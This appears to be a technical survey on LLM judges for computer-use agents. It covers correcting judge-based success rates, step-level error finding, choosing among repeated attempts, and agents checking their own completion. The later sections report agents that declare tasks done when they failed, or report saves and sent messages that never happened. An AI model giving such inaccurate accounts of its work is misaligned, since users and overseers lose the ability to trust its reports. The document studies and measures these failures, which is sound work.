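It is hard to tell how much the agent improved the judge, because the agent tested every change on the same 140 runs, and kappa could move by several hundredths even when the judge hadn't changed. In one case, the system rejected a set of edits because kappa had fallen below an earlier result. A repeat test with no changes then showed that the earlier result had been high by chance. When the agent made the same edits again, the system accepted them.

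## Reporting success rates from a judge

A benchmark score averages hundreds of verdicts, so the judge's mistakes affect the score. The judge from the first section accepts 25% of failed runs and rejects 5% of successful ones. Suppose it scores 1,000 runs from each of two agents whose true success rates on a benchmark are 10% and 80%.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that truly succeeded | 100 | 800 |
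| Successes that the judge accepts | 95 | 760 |
| Failures that the judge accepts | 225 | 50 |
| Reported success rate | 32% | 81% |

The stronger agent's score is nearly right, but the weaker agent's is more than three times its true value. As a result, the reported gap between them is 49 points instead of the true 70.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge with false positive rate $a$ and false negative rate $b$ overstates true success rates below $a/(a+b)$ and understates those above it. Here $a$ is 0.25 and $b$ is 0.05, so the threshold is about 83%. An agent that truly succeeds 95% of the time would score 91.5%.

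A strict judge also shrinks the gap between agents' success rates. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which presents the CUA-Recovery benchmark, compares a GPT-5.6 judge with human graders on 80 tasks attempted by two agents. The judge never passed an attempt that the human graders had failed, but it rejected some that they had passed. The human graders gave the agents success rates of 40.5% and 11.6%, while the judge gave them 29.7% and 9.3%, so the gap fell from 29 percentage points to 20. The judge rejected similar shares of each agent's successes, 4 of 15 for the stronger agent and 1 of 5 for the weaker one. The stronger agent's rate fell further mainly because it had more successes to reject.

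### Correcting the reported rate

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let $t$ be the true success rate and $r$ the reported one. The judge accepts a share $1-b$ of the successes and a share $a$ of the failures, so

$$r = t(1-b) + (1-t)a = a + t(1-a-b)$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. A test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones miscounts the sick in the same way. For the two agents, the correction gives

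$$\frac{0.32-0.25}{0.70} = 0.10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.81-0.25}{0.70} = 0.80$$

The denominator, $1-a-b$, is Youden's J, which measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts successes and failures equally often. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies errors in the other numbers. On the outside runs in CUAVerifierBench, WebVoyager's evaluator accepted 60% of the failures and rejected 12% of the successes, which gives a J of 0.28. With that judge, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of more than three points in the corrected rate.

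The formula gives a negative answer when the reported rate is below the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero when it uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. A slightly negative result can be due to chance, but a strongly negative one means that the error rates in the formula are wrong for these runs.

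### What a small human sample adds

In practice, a developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from runs that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty in those estimates with the uncertainty from the benchmark itself. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

$$\pm \frac{1.96}{1-a-b}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_f} + t^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_s}}$$

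Here $n$ is the number of runs the judge scored, and $m_f$ and $m_s$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs that people labelled.

Suppose each agent attempts 300 tasks, and the error rates come from the 100 labelled runs in the first section, 60 of which failed. The weaker agent's corrected rate is then 10% plus or minus 16 points, so its true rate could be from 0% to 26%. The uncorrected 32% has a margin of only about 5 points, but its range of 27% to 37% is well above the true 10%.

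Most of the 16-point margin comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 60 failed runs. Scoring thousands more runs with the judge would only reduce the margin to 14 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling more runs of whichever kind adds the most uncertainty. For this agent, their rule gives about 83 failures and 17 successes, which would also bring the margin to about 14 points.

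People could instead label 100 of the weaker agent's own runs, chosen at random, and ignore the judge. The margin of error would be about 6 points, much smaller than with the correction. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming that the judge scores a very large number of runs. If the judge's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15% for it to help. With error rates of 10%, it helps only if the agent's true success rate is between about 17% and 83%.

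None of the seven judges tested on pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark. The most accurate judge on OSReward, with error rates of 11% and 9%, would meet it for agents in the middle of the range.

### Using human labels and verdicts together

A developer who has both human labels and judge verdicts for the same agent can combine them with prediction-powered inference. This method starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to adjust for an unrepresentative sample of labeled runs.

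Suppose people label 100 of the weaker agent's 300 runs, chosen at random, and pass 11. The judge passed 35 of those 100 runs but only 32% of all 300, so the sample probably contains slightly more successes than the full set. If $h$ is the human pass rate in the sample, and $r_{\text{all}}$ and $r_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's pass rates, the estimate is

$$\hat{t} = h + w\,(r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{sample}})$$

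The original method sets $w$ to 1, which gives 11 − 3 = 8%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. For yes-or-no verdicts, this weight is roughly the share of accepted runs that succeeded minus the share of rejected runs that did. For this judge and agent, about 30% of accepted runs succeeded and under 1% of rejected ones did, so $w$ is about 0.29 and the estimate is 10.1%.

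The table compares typical 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 300 judged runs per agent and 100 labelled runs. The second row uses the 100 labelled runs from the first section, while the last two rows use labelled runs from the agent being measured.

| Method | Agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time | Agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, uncorrected | ±5.3, around 32% | ±4.4, around 81% |
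| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±16.0 | ±10.5 |
| Human labels only | ±5.9 | ±7.8 |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 | ±6.4 |

The judge adds little for the weaker agent, because 70% of the runs it accepts failed. For the stronger agent, the judge reduces the margin of error about as much as labelling another 50 runs would.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends PPI++ over the Rogan-Gladen correction because it copes better with a poor judge. As J approaches zero, so does the best weight on the judge's verdicts, and the estimate relies on the human labels instead. The labelled runs have to be a random sample, though. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind require runs to be chosen independently of earlier results, so labelling only the runs with surprising verdicts would make the methods invalid.

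If a judge makes mistakes at the same rate whichever agent's runs it reads, 100 labelled runs are enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to correct the scores of any number of agents, while PPI++ needs new labels for each one. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction partly for this reason. In their simulations, it stayed unbiased when the share of successes differed between the labelled runs and the benchmark, while the prediction-powered estimate became biased. But those simulations kept the judge's error rates the same on both sets of runs.

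### Three benchmarks scored twice

We can use Rosset and colleagues' results to check whether a judge's error rates stay the same from one agent to another. They ran two agents, the small Fara-7B and one built on GPT-5, on three web benchmarks, and scored the runs with both each benchmark's own judge and the Universal Verifier. The error rates in the table treat the verifier's outcome verdict as the truth.

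| Benchmark | Agent | Own judge's success rate | Universal Verifier's success rate | Own judge's false positive rate | Own judge's false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 60% | 1% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 72% | 2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 23% | 17% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 49% | 24% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25% | 14% |
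| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 49% | 17% |

GPT-5 leads on every benchmark under both judges, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. On WebVoyager, the lead is 16 points with the benchmark's own judge and 33 with the Universal Verifier. On WebTailBench, it is 23 points with the benchmark's own judge and 17 with the Universal Verifier.

On Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark's own judge, WebJudge, has a false positive rate of 23% for Fara-7B and 49% for GPT-5. Suppose a developer measured the error rates on Fara-7B and used them to correct GPT-5's score:

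$$\frac{0.62-0.23}{1-0.23-0.17} = 0.65$$

The Universal Verifier puts GPT-5's success rate at 48.6%, so the corrected 65% is further from that figure than the original 62%. Using GPT-5's error rates to correct Fara-7B's score gives −62%, which is meaningless.

The Universal Verifier's own mistakes could explain much of the difference between 23% and 49%. It rejected about 31% of the real successes among CUAVerifierBench's outside runs. If it rejected the same proportion of GPT-5's successes on Online-Mind2Web, about 40% of the GPT-5 runs it rejected there were actually successes, and WebJudge would be counted as wrong whenever it accepted one. For Fara-7B, which has few successes to reject, only about 5% of the rejected runs would be successes. Rosset and colleagues have no human labels for GPT-5's runs, so their data can't show how much of the difference these mistakes explain.

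Human labels show that a judge's error rates differ between agents. The success and agreement rates that Xue and colleagues published for WebJudge running on GPT-4o imply a false positive rate against human labels of about 14% for Agent-E and 37% for Operator. WebJudge reported a 71.8% success rate for Operator. Correcting that figure with Agent-E's error rates raises it to 79%, but people passed only 61.3% of Operator's runs. The false positive rate is probably higher for Operator because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes, as Andrade and colleagues' tests suggested.

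A shared correction can even put the wrong model ahead. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. The judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09), but it did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). PPI++, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points rather than the true 4.8.

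### How far off was the original score?

The Universal Verifier's scores need correcting too, and for Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web the error rates come from the same agent and benchmark. People labelled 106 of those runs once before they saw the verifier's verdicts and again afterwards. With the earlier labels, the verifier's 15.8% becomes

$$\frac{0.158-0.05}{1-0.05-0.62} = 0.33$$

With the later labels, the same formula gives about 19%. WebJudge reported 32.2%, which is almost exactly right by the earlier labels and 13 points too high by the later ones. The later labels are probably closer to the truth, since most of the changes seem to have corrected oversights. But a small change in the labels moved the estimate by 14 points, because the sample contains at most about 30 successes.

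The WebVoyager score is harder to defend. Even if the Universal Verifier wrongly rejected a third of Fara-7B's successes on that benchmark and accepted no failures, the true success rate would be about 57%, below the reported 74.6%.

### How Online-Mind2Web reports its scores

Online-Mind2Web publishes separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation. For the automatic one, its maintainers require everyone to run WebJudge on o4-mini, start each task on the specified website, and provide action logs without the agent's own statements.

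Human evaluation is the main measure on Online Mind2Web. The data company Careerflow has been the benchmark's official partner for human evaluation since July 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*). Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* requires both a WebJudge result and a human evaluation, and describes WebJudge as "6 to 10% off". Careerflow has a financial interest in this comparison because it sells the human evaluation, but other figures also suggest that WebJudge can be quite inaccurate.

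Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a software vendor's collection of published scores, lists results that the company Yutori reported for two later agents. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0% with human raters and 57.3% with WebJudge, and Claude 4.0 scored 61.0% and 47.7%. Xue and colleagues found an average gap between human and WebJudge scores of 3.8 points across their six agents. Claude 4.0 and Operator (61.3%) have almost the same human score, but Operator's WebJudge score is almost 11 points higher. Different teams produced these results, so some of the difference may come from how they ran and rated the agents.

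These raters found WebJudge too strict, while the Universal Verifier found it too lenient on the same benchmark. This is probably partly because the Universal Verifier also judges the closing answer, which WebJudge isn't given.

### What a report should state

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting judge-based scores in general. For a computer-use benchmark, a reader needs to know:

- The judge's model, version and prompt. Changing WebJudge's model from GPT-4o to o4-mini lowered Operator's score from 71.8% to 58.3% on the same runs.
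- What the judge saw: which screenshots, and whether it had the actions, the agent's reasoning and the closing answer.
- Whether the score is raw or corrected, and by what method.
- How many runs of each agent people checked, how the team chose them, and both of the judge's error rates for each agent.
- A confidence interval and what it covers. It might include the choice of tasks, the human sample, the judge's inconsistency from one reading to the next, or all of these. When two agents attempt the same tasks, the interval for their difference should compare them task by task.
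- How many runs never finished, met a block or dropped out of the count, and how the score treats them.

Current benchmarks follow parts of this list. *MyPCBench* names its judge model, publishes the prompt, and reports that the judge sees every action and screenshot and that agents get at most 100 turns. But it cites the human check on Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, as evidence that the judge is reliable. The judge may be less reliable on MyPCBench's personal-computer tasks.

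*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on tasks that depend on a user's preferences, compares its judge with human labels on 100 of its own runs. The judge matched the labels on 95.7% of the individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89, although only one person labelled each run. The team also rescored every run with Gemini 3.7 Flash and got consistent results, so the scores don't depend on one particular judge, but the two judges could share a bias.

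Whether unfinished runs are counted can change a success rate more than any correction. In AgentRewardBench, 707 of the 1,302 runs went over the step limit, and people judged only 44 of those successful. The agents succeeded in 27% of all runs and in 52% of the runs that they ended themselves. In Rosset and colleagues' comparison, 17% of Fara-7B's WebTailBench runs never terminated, compared with 8% of GPT-5's, so excluding such runs would have helped Fara-7B more.

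A success rate also depends on how missing runs are counted. Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to score 276 of GPT-5's runs on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks. It passed 48.6% of those runs, but the rate is 44.7% if the 24 missing runs count as failures. If a benchmark publishes its verdict for each task, as Online-Mind2Web does, readers can recalculate the score under whichever rule they prefer.

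## Scoring single steps and choosing among attempts

A benchmark score needs only a yes or no for each run. A developer repairing an agent also needs to know which step went wrong, and a judge's rejection of a 50-step run doesn't show that. A system that makes several attempts at a task has to choose one to keep, and if the judge accepts four out of ten, its verdicts don't show which of the four is best.

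### Finding the step that went wrong

The right label for a step can depend on what happens afterwards. Suppose a user wants a table at Lucia's on Friday, and at step 6 the agent clicks Saturday in the calendar. The booking is still fine if the agent notices at step 9 and switches to Friday. If it never notices, step 6 ruins the run, even though every later click is sensible.

Wan and colleagues tested SeekJudge on CUAStepBench, a set of 278 hard-to-judge runs with a human label for each of the 5,634 steps. A step counts as an error only if it harmed the final result or a later step used its wrong result. A detour or an ignored warning counts as correct if the agent later recovered. Only about 500 steps are errors under this rule.

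| Judge | F1 on whole runs | F1 on steps | Flagged steps that were errors | Errors that the judge found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 82% | not tested | | |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 78% | no step labels | | |
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 46% | 49% | 43% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74% | 38% | 45% | 33% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 69% | 38% | 50% | 31% |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 67% | 21% | 67% | 13% |

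The best step judge found about 215 of the 500 errors and raised about 225 false alarms. It still judged about 91% of steps correctly, but a judge that never flagged an error would do equally well. SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* reports F1 for this reason.

The two F1 columns are not directly comparable, because errors are rare among steps while successes are common among runs. Going by the human expert's figures, about 52% of the runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of about 69%. A judge that flagged every step would have an F1 of only 16%. Relative to these baselines, the step judges are better than they look in the table, and the run judges are worse. Still, more than half of the steps that the best step judge flags are harmless.

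Finding errors also takes closer reading than judging a whole run. Asking questions about individual screenshots raised SeekJudge's F1 by 7.0 points when it scored steps, three times the gain when it judged whole runs.

### What makes a step good or bad

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, defines a correct step by its effect on the chance of success. If $o_i$ is the screen before a step and $o_{i+1}$ the screen after it, the step is correct when

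$$p(\text{success} \mid o_{i+1}) > p(\text{success} \mid o_i)$$

This definition allows several valid routes, since an unusual step is fine if it brings the agent closer to the goal. But nobody can observe these probabilities, and they depend on which agent continues the run. Clicking Saturday hardly matters if the agent always checks its bookings, but it probably makes the run fail if the agent never does.

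Annotators found it hard to reliably identify redundant steps, which don't change the chance of success, so the benchmark mostly leaves them out. It labels 346 key actions from OSWorld runs rather than every step. 182 are good actions that weren't the obvious choice, and 164 are bad actions that looked reasonable. Some of the bad actions come from successful runs and some of the good ones from failed runs, so a judge can't infer the label from the run's outcome.

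The team's best method accepts only unanimous votes from an ensemble of judges. It was correct on 82% of the actions it called good and 85% of those it called bad, compared with 90% and 93% for verdicts on whole runs. These figures would not hold in ordinary runs, where bad steps are much rarer. If a judge caught 85% of bad steps and wrongly flagged 15% of good ones, about 84% of its flags would be correct on CUARewardBench, where 47% of the labelled actions are bad, but only about 36% would be correct on CUAStepBench, where about 9% of steps are errors.

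### Following a run through its subgoals

Another approach is to ask which part of the task each step was working on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, split 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. They kept only tasks whose subgoals have to be completed in order. For every step, annotators answered up to four questions:

1. Which subgoal did the step target?
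2. Was that subgoal feasible on this computer?
3. If so, did the step make progress on it?
4. Did the step complete it?

Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the entire run in one request, including up to hundreds of screenshots, and answers the same questions. This costs about 80 cents per run at the judge's highest reasoning setting.

The table compares how well it and a second person each agree with the human labels. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. A question counts only if the answer to the previous one was right.

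| Question | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Subgoal feasible | 61.9% | 91.6% |
| Progress made | 74.7% | 94.1% |
| Subgoal completed | 94.3% | 97.6% |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising when the agent had completed a subgoal. This is easier than finding errors, because the judge has a list of what to look for and a completed subgoal often leaves a visible result. The subgoals also had to be completed in a fixed order, which removes much of the difficulty caused by multiple valid routes, so the judge might do worse on tasks that allow more freedom.

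The judge was much worse at recognising infeasible subgoals. People marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, and the judge did so in 5.1%. With its reasoning switched off, the judge marked 9.7% as infeasible, so reasoning made it more optimistic. Its macro-F1 of 61.9% is modest, since a judge that called everything feasible would score about 46%. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective. If a menu option seems to be missing, it may not exist, or it may be in a submenu that the agent hasn't opened. Progress can be ambiguous too, for example when an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug.

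Step labels can expose problems that a verdict on the whole run misses. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one run, but at one point it spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

### Grading successful runs

A judge could also grade how well a successful run went. Sun and colleagues tested this on the 440 successful runs in OSReward. People rated each run on alignment, which covers unrequested side effects, and on efficiency. A run scores 1 for efficiency if its path was nearly expert, 0.5 if it took visible detours, and 0 if it was mostly trial and error.

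GPT-5.5 was the best judge overall, with a balanced accuracy of 58.7% on alignment and 68.2% on efficiency. It averaged 63.5%, compared with 50% for a judge that gives every run the same rating. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 60.8%. Both models are right about 90% of the time when judging only whether a run succeeded.

Alignment was harder because judges gave almost every run the top rating, while people gave a lower rating to 59 of the 439 runs with alignment labels.

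Judges were slightly better at ranking runs than at rating them. Sun and colleagues took pairs of runs that people had rated differently and checked how often the judge gave the better run the higher rating, counting ties as half. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65.6%. They conclude that the judges can partly tell good runs from worse ones but put the boundaries between ratings in the wrong place. However, these two judges did only three to five points better at ranking than at rating, and Gemini 3 Flash did no better.

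### Picking one run out of ten

An agent that fails a task once may complete it on another try. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the potential gain on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents do by typing commands. A perfect judge choosing from all the runs on the benchmark's leaderboard would find a successful run for 98.9% of the tasks.

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts falls well short of this on difficult tasks. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts and only one succeeds. The judge from the first section accepts 95% of successes and 25% of failures, so it will usually accept the good run along with two or three bad ones. Picking at random among the accepted runs gives the right one about 36% of the time. That is better than the 10% from picking at random among all ten, but it loses most of the possible benefit.

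Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, compare the attempts with each other instead. Their method, Behavior Judge, has three steps:

1. The agent attempts the task several times, each time from the same starting state.
2. For each action, a model looks at the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For clicks and drags, it gets a marker at the pointer's position and an enlarged view of the area around it, so that it can notice when a click on "Save" missed the button. These notes, with the first and last screenshots, form a short account of the run.
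3. Another model reads all the accounts in a single multiple-choice question and picks the best run. Its instructions tell it to cite and contrast specific facts.

They tested it on 361 OSWorld tasks with their own agent, Agent S3, and a limit of 100 steps per run.

| Model running the agent | One run | Ten runs, Behavior Judge picks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
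| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five runs each | | 72.6% |

The best result slightly exceeded the human score of 72.4%. Agents have since improved, and Wang and colleagues cite a score of 83.4% on OSWorld for Claude Opus 5. But the gain from choosing among ten runs was substantial, at 10 points for GPT-5 Mini and 7 for GPT-5.

### Why comparing can be easier than judging

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also adapted WebJudge to score each of GPT-5 Mini's ten runs separately from 1 to 5, then chose the run with the highest score, breaking ties at random. This reached 50.4%, hardly better than making one attempt. Because WebJudge scores runs separately and also doesn't use the written accounts, the test doesn't isolate the effect of comparing runs, but there are good reasons to think that the comparison itself helps.

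Comparing attempts helps a judge see where to look. Suppose two attempts at the Lucia's booking are identical up to the contact form. In one account, the agent then reaches a page with a confirmation number. In the other, it types a phone number and stops. Lenient judges often fail to notice that something is missing when they see only the second run, but a judge that sees both only has to notice the difference.

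Comparing runs also avoids the need to set a passing mark. If a judge is too generous to every run by the same amount, the order of the runs doesn't change. Scoring each run separately on a short scale loses that order, because many runs get the same score. Kwok and colleagues found that an ordinary judge gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench.

Their remedy is to average all possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, instead of taking only the most likely score. Suppose the model gives one run a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of scoring 16, and gives another a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 14. Taking the most likely score gives both runs 15, but the averages are 15.4 and 14.6, so the first run wins. With 20 score levels, this method raised the share of pairs in which the successful run beat the failed one from 73.1% to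 77.5%. It still gets more than one pair in five wrong, and the benchmark did not include screenshots.

Comparing every pair among 20 runs takes 190 comparisons. To reduce that number, Kwok and colleagues first compare each run with two others, placing it first in one comparison and second in the other because models can favour one position. They then compare every run with only the few leaders from that round. With three leaders, the two rounds take 74 comparisons.

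### When every attempt fails

Behavior Judge always picks a run, even if none succeeded. In that case, it probably picks the failure that looks most like a success. A run's rank among the ten doesn't show whether it completed the task, so a user still needs a separate verdict on the chosen run.

That verdict is less reliable than the judge's usual error rate suggests. Suppose a system makes ten attempts and keeps any run that the judge from the first section accepts. If all ten failed and the judge's mistakes were unrelated, it would accept at least one of them with a probability of

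$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

The judge's mistakes on one task are probably correlated, so the true figure should be lower, but still well above 25%. More attempts give the agent more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to accept a failure. Extra attempts help only if the agent sometimes completes the task.

Making several complete attempts also requires several copies of the computer. Each attempt on OSWorld can start from a fresh virtual machine, but ten attempts on a live booking site could leave the user with ten reservations at the same restaurant.

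An agent on a live site could instead compare possible actions before taking one. GTA1, an earlier system, does this at every step and scored 63.4% on OSWorld with GPT-5. A system that chose among ten complete runs scored 69.9%, though the two systems also use different agents. Choosing step by step commits the agent to one plan, and the judge has to rate each action before its consequences are known.

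## Agents that decide whether their own task is complete

In most systems, the agent ends its own attempt by issuing a "done" action or writing a closing message. Before doing so, it usually looks at the screen and considers whether anything is missing. This self-verification is often the only check a user gets on the agent's work.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, describe agents that declare a task complete when it isn't, and agents that complete a task without noticing and keep going. If the agent stops too early when booking a table at Lucia's, the user has no table on Friday. If it keeps going after the booking succeeds, it wastes time and may book a second table.

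*Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tests desktop agents for blind users, describes agents stopping too early or too late. An agent told to save a Word file as a PDF chose the right export option but never clicked the final Save button. In Excel, an agent created a new sheet, failed to recognise that it had finished, and kept adding more. Of 2,148 attempts that completed only part of a task, 410 (19%) involved trouble with stopping.

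How often an agent overlooks its own success depends on the model. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but did not report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times.

### How often "done" is wrong

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran a system built on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 OSWorld tasks and compared its claims with the benchmark's scripts:

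| | Agent claims success | Agent makes no such claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 267 | 23 | 290 |
| Run failed | 64 | 7 | 71 |
| Total | 331 | 30 | 361 |

When this agent judges its own runs, it has a false positive rate of 90% and a false negative rate of 8%. Its claims of success are right 80.7% of the time, but 80.3% of all its runs succeeded, so a claim of success gives the user almost no new information.

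The agent could also declare a task failed, but it never did so in about 9,100 model calls. In one run it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, but then declared it done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception.

A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, made more informative claims. It succeeded on 32.1% of the same tasks, and 44.9% of its claims of success were correct.

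Agents do worse at judging completion when something unexpected happens. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) changes how websites behave during a task. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99% to 100% of these altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those declarations were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but they were still wrong in 55% and 58% of those cases, respectively.

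### When a second look helps

An agent has a large advantage over a judge that reads stored screenshots because it can still act. It can reopen a file, reload a page or open the list of reservations to see some of the state that the screenshots don't show. But it may also repeat its own mistakes when it checks its work. If it misread the calendar and booked the wrong day, it may misread the confirmation page in the same way.

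The chance that a wrong result gets through a check is

$$P(\text{wrong and accepted}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks. The judge from the first section accepts 25% of failed runs, so 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of all tasks would be failures accepted as successes. If the agent instead checked its own work and accepted 90% of its failures, that share would be 18%.

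*Odds Law* (2026) describes the benefit in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

For the judge from the first section, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8, which raises odds of 4 to 1 to about 15 to 1. For the qwen3.7-plus agent, it is 0.92 / 0.90, or about 1.02, which leaves the odds almost unchanged.

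The formula is easy to misuse, because a checker's error rate on one set of failures may not apply to another. Suppose half of an agent's failures come from a misreading that the checker shares, and the checker accepts all of those. If it accepts 25% of the rest, P(accept given wrong) is 62.5%, and 12.5% of tasks end as accepted failures instead of 5%. Repeating the check would catch more of the other failures but none of the shared ones, so at least 10% of tasks would still end as accepted failures. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a verifier errs on 2% of ordinary cases and on up to 100% of cases where it fails together with the workers.

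Two copies of the same model can fail on many of the same tasks. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a related experiment in which two copies worked in sequence, and both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. If each failed on 20% of missions and the failures were unrelated, the figure would be 11%. Using a different model made the failures less correlated, but changing only the vendor did not. Some of the overlap may come from the first copy passing its mistakes to the second.

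A fresh copy of the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which is about software, warns that a second agent can inherit the first one's misunderstanding by reading its code or explanations. But *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that even the same model can check usefully if it focuses on one specific claim and looks up new evidence. For a computer-use agent, that means opening the reservations page is a much better check than thinking again about the last screenshot.

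The agent also has to use the evidence it finds. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model labeled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

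### Measuring self-checks in terminal agents

The closest careful measurement of self-checks comes from agents that work by typing commands. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten of them on TerminalBench 2.1. They separated the check from the work in three steps:

1. Model judges found the point in each run at which the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded what the agent's own checks then concluded.
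2. The researchers replayed the run up to that point on a fresh machine and used the benchmark's official test to find out whether the solution was right.
3. They compared the agent's conclusion with the test, then looked at whether the agent had repaired the errors it found.

The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. The table shows what a typical 100 first solutions would look like, calculated from the averages that Luo and colleagues report:

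| | Check reports an error | Check finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution wrong | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| First solution right | 3 | 28 | 31 |

Error reports were correct 93% of the time, but the checks missed almost 40% of the wrong solutions. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The agents then repaired about half of the errors they had found. Final solutions were correct about 25 percentage points more often than first ones.

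These results also suggest why an agent's final "done" can be such weak evidence of success. By the end of a run, the agent has already fixed many of the mistakes it can recognise, so most of the remaining failures look like successes to it.

Agents can learn to check their own work better. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a first solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's part of the run. This raised the success rates of three models by 10 to 17 points. Training on complete runs by the stronger model helped less, by 4 to 9 points, probably because the small model never trained on mistakes like its own.

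All of this is command-line work, where an agent can run a test and read an exact error message. An agent that works from screenshots has less precise evidence, so its checks may well be worse.

### Success messages without evidence

Sometimes the false success comes from the software that connects the model to the screen. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 335 failures in 40 open-source applications. They started from about 2,000 issue reports, confirmed 99 faults, then looked for the same faults in the other applications.

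Several of the failures involve success that nothing had confirmed:

- The web agent gemini-browser declared that it had saved a file without writing one.
- The browser agent skyvern performed an action and immediately marked it as completed, without looking at the page again.
- The desktop agent cua reported that a key press had worked before the screen had finished updating, so the next screenshot still showed the old state.
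- UI-TARS-desktop typed a WhatsApp message and clicked the send button, but its own status window covered the button and received the click. WhatsApp never sent the message.

In 119 of the 335 failures, the software did the wrong thing without crashing or showing an error message. A self-check that relies on the software's report would pass many of these, but one that reopened the WhatsApp conversation would find no new message.

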